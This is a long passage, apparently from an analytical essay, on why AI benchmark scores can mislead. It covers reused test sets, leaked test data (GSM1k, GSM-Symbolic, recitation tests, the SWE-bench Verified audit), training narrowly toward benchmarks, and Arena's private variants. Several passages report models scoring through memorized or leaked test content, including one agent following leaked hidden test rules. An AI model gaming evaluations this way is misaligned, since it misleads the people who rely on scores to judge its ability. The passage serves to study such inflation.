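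One of those two collections varied the conditions systematically, so Schneider and colleagues could estimate what made overtuning more likely. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Repeated cross-validation, which puts every example in the validation set at some point, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single validation set. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

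In the master's thesis *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder (2024) tested for adaptive overfitting by comparing random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide which setting to try next. Random search ignores those scores, so its validation scores should not be inflated on average, although the winning setting's score will be. Bayesian optimization can concentrate on settings that happen to suit the validation data, which may inflate its average score too. Schröder found significant adaptive overfitting by Bayesian optimization on 41 of 48 classification tasks, but little on most of the 16 regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number.

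This result contradicts any claim that adaptive overfitting doesn't happen in practice. But the search programs used every score in full, often with little data, and an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Schneider and colleagues describe a later paper by Schröder and others in which Bayesian optimization again inflated scores more than random search, but found models that did slightly better on new data. Schröder and others also tried adding Thresholdout to the search, which cut overfitting by 12% but made the chosen models 0.3% worse on average. In Schneider and colleagues' own analysis, Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more likely but reduced its size.

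These studies also give mixed evidence on whether more classes help when there is no deliberate attack. Schröder found no benefit, while the later paper reported less inflation on tasks with more than two classes. Schneider and colleagues saw less overtuning on such tasks in two collections, but the two-class tasks in both collections used a different scoring rule, which may explain the difference.

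### When reuse is likely to be safe

A higher score identifies the better of two models if the real difference between them is larger than the difference in their luck. Fregonara and colleagues write this condition, for models a and b, as

|A(a) − A(b)| > |B(a) − B(b)|

where A is true accuracy and B is the error due to the particular examples in the test set. On ImageNet, with its 50,000 pictures, long-term progress met it comfortably. Mania and colleagues put the gain from AlexNet to the best models of 2019 at about 17 points, on the measure that allows five guesses.

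Much smaller leads on much smaller tests are less reliable. If two models disagree on a share d of n items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). With 15% disagreement, a half-point lead reaches two standard errors only with about 24,000 items. With 500 items, the standard error is 1.7 points, before any allowance for reuse. Comparisons between strong models are not always less reliable, because strong models tend to agree more and their scores vary less. Mania and colleagues suggest that a test set can become harder to overfit as models improve, although the differences worth measuring also shrink.

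The harm from reusing a test set also depends on how much developers learn from each submission and how they use it. A person who notices only new records learns little about individual test items. A program that makes thousands of submissions and uses every decimal of every score is closer to the attacker in the proofs. But adaptive search is not always harmful. Bertran and colleagues' explorers saw exact scores for up to several hundred versions and showed no clear overfitting with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples.

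These explanations all assume that developers learn about the test set only through scores. That assumption fails if test questions leak into a language model's training data.

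## Fresh mathematics questions and leaked test data in language models

Each score on a test of 1,319 questions reveals at most about ten bits, whereas a web page that lists the questions with their answers reveals all the answers. Language models train on text from much of the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too, so a model can memorize test answers before anyone has scored it. Limiting submissions, adding noise to scores, and using the Ladder do not prevent this, because these methods restrict only what scores reveal. Arora and Zhang's argument from short training recipes also fails, because even a short recipe can include training on a copy of the web, which may contain the test answers.

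Few developers publish their training data, so researchers mostly have to look for signs of leaks in what the finished models do.

### Writing GSM1k to match GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The problems require only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models were solving over 95% of them, but it was unclear how much of this was due to memorization.

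*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a fresh test set that follows the example of Recht and colleagues' image replicas. The team worked at Scale AI, a company that produces training data. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one that took as many, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

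Further checks suggested that the new problems were no harder. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, though a trial this small could easily miss a difference of a few percent. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, but the result for one of them, GPT-2, is weak evidence because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

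### Which models dropped

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with two prompts. The first was a standard prompt containing five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the second used examples from elsewhere. The table shows selected results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
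| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The largest drop in score was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. Scores for the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly dropped.

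For a model that scores about 75%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is 1.7 points, so a drop of three points could be due to chance. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the 5% level. With the other prompt, 12 did, and only five did significantly worse with both. Zhang and colleagues say that the same families stand out with either prompt, but the results are weak evidence about most individual models.

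People still quote the more alarming figures from the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from May 2024. That version used 1,250 problems and reported a largest drop of 13 points. The scoring software's default settings had cut off some models' answers before they had finished reasoning, so the team raised the limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens for the final version. Scale's web summary of the paper still gives the 13% figure.

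Even the smaller drops could change a ranking. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 2.4 points above Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7.0 points below it on GSM1k. The replicas of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet produced no reversal of that size. The absolute scores may understate a model's ability, because the software marked a correct answer wrong if its format was unexpected. DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other.

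Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models dropped so little. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen some of them made no difference. They favour the second because they think Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for only its largest model. However, one small Mistral model lost just 0.9 points, which slightly weakens this argument. A simpler reason is that a model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided can gain at most seven points from memorizing the test, so leaks affect its score less.

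A model can score lower on new problems and still solve many of them without having memorized the answers. Phi-2's score fell by about six points, but it still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Looking for memorized text

A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate how probable it finds a whole test problem. Text that was in the training data tends to get a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per character:

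(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the ith token of the problem and c is the number of characters. Dividing by characters allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

When models gave the GSM8K test problems a higher probability, their scores also tended to drop more on GSM1k. The paper is inconsistent about how strong this link was. Its abstract gives 0.36 as the squared rank correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6, while the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation. The main text's figure fits the other statistics better, and it would mean that differences in probability account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by drop. The first version of the paper had 0.32 instead of 0.36.

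Leaks explain only part of the drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the automatic judge used in its training conveyed the correct reasoning, even if the problems themselves never appeared in its training data. The Llemma models, whose training data are public, were trained on a few GSM8K test problems and gave the test a high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22B gave the test the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

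### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Writing a thousand new problems by hand is expensive. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of new names and numbers, making 5,000 variants. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the variants. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the variants, and Mathstral 7B fell from 80.0% to 74.0%, but GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

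Mirzadeh and colleagues offered leaked test problems as one explanation. When they changed only the names, scores stayed much closer to the originals than when they changed the numbers. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, since only the new numbers would usually make those answers wrong. So would poor arithmetic, if the new numbers were harder to work with. They went further and suggested that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

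The statistics do not support such a broad claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether scores on the 50 sets of variants differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But a score of 85% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in a later version of their paper that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

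Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that treats the 50 variants of a problem as related. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, before any correction for testing so many models. The researchers also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range of numbers did not increase significantly. After accounting for the larger numbers, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. With only 100 original problems, a drop of several points may not be significant, so the other twelve models' scores may have dropped as well.

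GSM-Symbolic's most famous result came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o fell to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini, which had solved 85% of the original problems, solved 18%. This tests distraction more than memory, and later models do much better on it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude wrote new ones, and accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept 117 of 945. On those, the models lost between zero and two points, which could be chance. Because GPT-4o was also in the original study, its small loss here suggests that many of the earlier mistakes came from clauses a careful reader might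 also have taken into account. However, the strict filter may also have left the clauses that were easiest to ignore.

### Models that recite the test

The studies described so far inferred leaks from scores and probabilities. Qin, Xie and colleagues (November 2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found more direct evidence by letting models keep writing. They used base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received the usual prompt of a few solved examples and one test question. The researchers disabled the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept producing questions and answers in the same format. They then compared these with the rest of the test set.

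A test item counted as leaked only if the output contained the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing were allowed, but paraphrases did not count. The researchers excluded text already in the prompt. One of the benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Given problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original.

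Qin and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. They also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by counting every leaked item as wrong while keeping it in the total.

| Base model | GSM8K leaked | HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
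| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points, about a third of them from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given the first sentence can produce the second without having seen it before, so Qin and colleagues do not regard those matches as evidence of leaks.

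The recitations are very hard to explain unless the test was in ERNIE's training data. They are weaker evidence of how well ERNIE would have done without it, because the Anti-Hack score gives no credit for leaked problems, even those the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, yet the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite, close to DeepSeek's overall score of 84.2%. The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the rest, and the other three models scored roughly 50% on the whole test.

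If the average left out leaked items instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE would score about 84 and still rank first. But that score is probably too high, because the training data may also have included items the model did not recite. For example, HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions with stricter tests. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked because the official solutions also had to match. The true score lies between the two averages, and nobody can calculate it from the outputs alone.

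The evidence for the title's claim that leaks are accelerating is weaker, because Qin and colleagues did not run the recitation test on any older base models. They did compare two generations of Moonshot AI's Kimi model on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, following up a report by Schaeffer and Räuker. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary attempts, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some rules may be guessable, but a difference that large is hard to explain by guessing.

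### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A faulty test sometimes makes leaked knowledge more valuable. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the bug report and the code, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems checked by software engineers, and developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major model release.

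In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to do the same, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

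- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix need not have. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

Since OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found hard, the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Further gains would then increasingly depend on having seen the answers.

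There were signs that models had seen the test problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a particular release of the software had added it. To check more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce official fixes or exact wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

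GPT-5 could see the official fix while it questioned the models, so it could have given them hints, although a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI also did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. The audit therefore shows that leaks affected models from all three companies, but not how many points the leaks added to their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there and no complete official fix.

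### What each method can miss

Verbatim recitation is the most convincing evidence of a leak, but its absence proves little, because a model may have learned a test answer without being able to recite the question, or may recite it only after a different prompt. Checking for recitation also works best on base models, and many companies release only the finished assistant. OpenAI's questioning avoids this limitation but requires ruling out hints in the questions.

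The probability a model assigns to a test problem can reveal memorization too weak for the model to recite the problem. But a high probability may just mean that the problem is worded in an ordinary way, or that the model has read many similar ones. Further training can also change the probabilities a lot while hardly changing the drop in score on fresh questions, as the two versions of Mixtral show. Outsiders also need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

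Both methods handle paraphrases poorly, and so does the usual precaution against leaks, which is to delete training documents that share long sequences of words with a benchmark. If a website has rewritten James's letters as Maria's postcards and kept the numbers, the filter will probably miss it, and so will any search of the model's output for exact matches. The answer is still 624, so a model that has learned it may have an advantage on the original question. Some developers also filter by similarity of meaning, which should catch more paraphrases, but a strict filter would also remove legitimate practice problems.

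Fresh questions avoid this difficulty because they measure the inflation directly, whatever caused it. Their main limits are cost and precision. A set of about 1,200 problems can't reliably detect inflation of two or three points, and the results can mislead if the new problems are harder than the old ones, as happened with ImageNet. Fresh questions also lose their freshness over time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but they had to send its problems to the companies whose models they tested, and they promised to publish the set by June 2025. A lower score on fresh questions also can't show whether a model memorized the test or its developer trained it on thousands of very similar problems.

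## Training toward a test without seeing its questions

A developer who has removed every copy of GSM8K from the training data can still raise a model's score on it by training the model on hundreds of thousands of similar problems. People now call this benchmaxxing, from the internet slang "maxxing". In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues reserve the word for optimizing toward a benchmark without training on its test items. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, uses it more loosely, to include tuning the software around a model and comparing a company's newest results with its rivals' older ones.

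### How clean data can raise a score

Some developers add practice material in the format of the test. The training text for Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instructions and answers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA targeted IFEval, a benchmark for following exact instructions, by combining artificial instructions with constraints from the benchmark's categories.

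A developer can also train a model toward a test without writing any practice questions. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of pretraining text and chose among them largely by comparing benchmark scores. If more pages from exam-preparation websites raise the MMLU score, the mixture will contain more of them, even if nobody set out to teach the test. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training language models, describes data mixtures, hyperparameters and the choice of version to release as depending on benchmark scores.

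The most direct method is to reward the model for answers that the benchmark's grader would score highly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. When a benchmark's grader is a short program, such as one that counts sentences, the developer can use the same program in training with different prompts.

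Checks for leaked test questions don't detect this kind of training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 practice tasks for AI agents with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. Such a search can rule out copying, but it doesn't measure how many points the practice adds to a benchmark score.

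### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much such preparation had affected scores on MMLU and GSM8K. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, roughly when developers began to report the pretraining practices described above. To compare models that had used different amounts of computation, they fitted this formula:

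accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

In the formula, r is the score from guessing and C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, about six per parameter per token of text. A model only guesses until log C passes the threshold c, and then its accuracy rises steadily with log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

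That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further on specialised data) and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Many older models that had been guessing improved by more than ten points, while the newer models gained little by comparison. After this training, the lead on both tests had shrunk by more than 90%, to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

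The researchers also produced such a lead on purpose. They trained some of the older models on the practice data for a single pass and compared them with the same models without that training. The practised versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received further practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

Leaked questions probably explain little of the MMLU result, because the lead depended on the format. MMLU lists four answers and asks for the letter of the right one. ARC, a set of school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally list no options, and the model's answer is whichever of four continuations it assigns the highest probability. In that format the newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points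 on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU nearly eliminated the lead there. The newer models were evidently better at answering questions with lettered options, with little sign of greater knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 problems presumably teaches some mathematics, so the newer models may have had a real skill that the older ones then acquired. The experiment shows that the older models could acquire it with relatively little computation. Comparing models at equal pretraining computation also hides progress in making models smaller. Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining computation, and it takes far less computation to run.

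Lack of practice can also make a model look less able than it is. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above guessing only at around 10²² operations of pretraining. Researchers have taken such thresholds as evidence that some abilities emerge suddenly in large models. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The model size needed to beat guessing fell from 6.9 billion parameters to 410 million.

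### Instructions that were not on the list

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, according to *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of the same kind. A constraint might limit a summary to five sentences. All the constraints come from 25 templates, so a developer can train a model on every kind of constraint in the test without using any of its prompts. Some models with only two billion parameters score above 80%.

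Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 new constraints. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, and the researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's short list of constraints. But they had also chosen the new constraints to be challenging. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question, which is surely harder than keeping to a sentence limit. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores therefore reflects both overfitting and the difficulty of the new constraints.

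A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by varying the training while keeping the test the same. The researchers trained models on IFEval's templates but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well as those trained on the exact range, and often better. So some of what a model learns from this training is tied to particular numbers, and training on a wider range reduces this dependence.

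The Allen Institute for AI had tried to guard against narrow tuning in Tülu 3, an open model it released in 2024, by dividing its benchmarks into two suites. Its researchers used the development suite, which included IFEval, to choose data and methods, and kept the unseen suite for the final evaluation. This split applies the usual separation of validation and test sets to whole benchmarks. It can reveal tuning toward a type of question, which a held-out half of IFEval would miss because both halves would use the same 25 templates. If one suite is harder, their scores are not directly comparable, but researchers can compare how much a given change in training improves each.

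Pyatkin and colleagues, several of them at the same institute, later measured the small version of Tülu 3 at 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. They then took the version from just before its final training stage and rewarded it directly for satisfying constraints. The training prompts used IFEval's templates and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
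| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model improved substantially on constraints it had never practised, so training with a grader-like reward taught it more than the constraints on IFEval's list. This was a favourable case, though, because the same team wrote both the new practice constraints and IFBench, and designed both to cover skills such as counting and copying. The 12-point drop on AlpacaEval is a real drawback. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint over the recipe.

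### Familiar coding tasks with small changes

In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which tests coding agents for the same kind of narrowness. It builds on DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as 113 programming problems in five languages, vetted by experts. Lo and Lo altered the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents did much worse on the altered tasks.

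Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of attempts at the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model attempted every original task four times and every altered task twice. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are probably not due to chance, because the standard error of each would be no more than about seven points even if repeated attempts at a task always had the same outcome.

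They are also not due to a change of harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and time limits, because Qin and colleagues used the same one throughout. A harness can change a score a great deal. Marie cites a case in which the developers of the SWE-agent harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

However, the altered tasks may simply be harder. DeepSeek's success rate on them was 82% of its original rate, and Kimi's was 81%. The same figures would result if the changes made any competent model fail in a little under one in five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They would also result if both models had been trained toward DeepSWE to a similar extent.

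Qin and colleagues report no controls for difficulty, but several controls could help to separate these explanations. Programmers could attempt both versions of the tasks, as people did with the old and new questions for SQuAD and GSM8K. Researchers could also test Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on both versions. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the newer model has the same base and differs mainly in later training, including much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If that extra training was narrow, K3.1 Pro's score should fall more than K3's on the altered tasks.

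Results from other coding benchmarks are only loosely comparable. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), researchers inserted three user edits while agents worked on 25 DeepSWE tasks, and scores fell by an average of only 3.4 points. This suggests interference doesn't always lower scores by 13 points, but coping with another person's edits is a different problem from meeting a changed requirement, and most of the models were also different.

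Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is harder than version 1.1 by design, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Because harder tasks can affect models this unevenly, an unusually large drop on a harder test is weak evidence of tuning to the old one.

The kind of mistake would be more informative than the number. An agent that ignores a new requirement and submits the old solution has probably overfit to the old task, whereas one that attempts the new version and fails may just find it difficult. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found the first pattern on Terminal-Bench. When they edited a task to contradict one of its hidden test rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. Since the model had never been given that rule, this suggests the rule had leaked,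 but the same check could show how agents fail on MaxxBench. Without it, the drops show that DeepSWE scores overstate performance on slightly different tasks but don't establish the cause.

### Cheating or ordinary specialization

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a standard way to prepare. A ban on practising for benchmarks would be hard to enforce, because a training data mixture chosen by benchmark score may contain nothing that looks like a test.

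One can object to training toward a benchmark even if nobody has seen its questions. A developer who spends money on training for a famous benchmark can outrank one who spent it on abilities the benchmark doesn't cover, and buyers who see only the ranking will favor the first. Other developers then have a reason to do the same. Readers of a leaderboard seldom know how much each model was trained for the benchmark.

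Training toward a test seems legitimate when the test closely matches the job. A company that wants software to sort customer letters into four categories has good reason to train a model on that task, and the model's score on similar letters is the figure the company needs. But a developer misleads people by advertising a score from such training as a sign of wider ability, for instance by presenting MMLU as a measure of knowledge or IFEval as a measure of how well a model follows instructions in general. This is true even if the training data contained none of the test questions.

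Giving every model the same practice before testing removes much of the advantage of having trained toward the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend this as a default, noting that benchmarks meant to capture similar skills currently rank models differently. The method requires permission to train the models, which companies often withhold. It measures what a model can do after preparation, which suits a laboratory choosing a base model to build on. Someone choosing a finished assistant needs to know how it performs as released. New constraints or altered tasks are more useful for that, provided someone has checked their difficulty.

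## Choosing the best of many private variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own prompts and vote on the answers, so there is no fixed list of questions for a model to memorise or a developer to prepare for. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, and within two years it ran one of the most influential leaderboards in the field. Developers can still report results selectively, by entering many versions of a model in private and releasing whichever one voters like best.

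### How votes become a rating

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer or declares a tie.

A plain average of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

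1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts each one to a rating:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · β

On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win ten out of eleven battles. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

A model with a small lead wins only slightly more than half its battles, so measuring the lead takes many votes. After n battles against equally strong opponents, the standard error of β is 2/√n, which is about 347/√n rating points. That comes to 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since the formula treats the opponents' ratings as exact. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each rating and uses the intervals when it ranks the models.

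### Counting the hidden models

Developers can enter unreleased models under code names such as "goblin" or "deep-inertia". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigates how they used this option. Several of its authors had a stake in the matter because they worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

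Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a program that entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models "Who are you?" Arena discards a vote if a model reveals its identity, so the program did not affect the ratings. The answers pointed to 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

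A model's answers about its own origins are not always reliable. Answers from two of the private models identified them as Llama Nemotron, which NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama, and answers from some of Arena's own experimental systems identified them as ChatGPT. For seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, the evidence was one to four answers each. But the program could also easily miss models. It left 14 unidentified, and it found six private models from Cohere, whereas Arena, then named LMArena, counted nine over a slightly longer period. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the study's figures, but not its count of 27 for Meta.

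### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each variant has received about 1,200 votes, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. These inputs are illustrative because Meta's private ratings are not public. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured rating is expected to be about 22 points above that of the average variant.

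Only a fifth of the winner's lead in rating is due to ability, since the variance of ability is 25 and the total variance is 125. The winner is about 4.5 points better than the average variant, and the other 18 points of its lead are luck. The most able of the 27 variants would typically be 10 points better than average, so choosing by rating gives a little under half of the possible improvement.

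Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Spread of true ratings | Votes per variant | Winner's measured lead | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical models) | 1,200 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 22.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 points | 3,000 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| 20 points | 1,200 | 44.7 | 35.7 |

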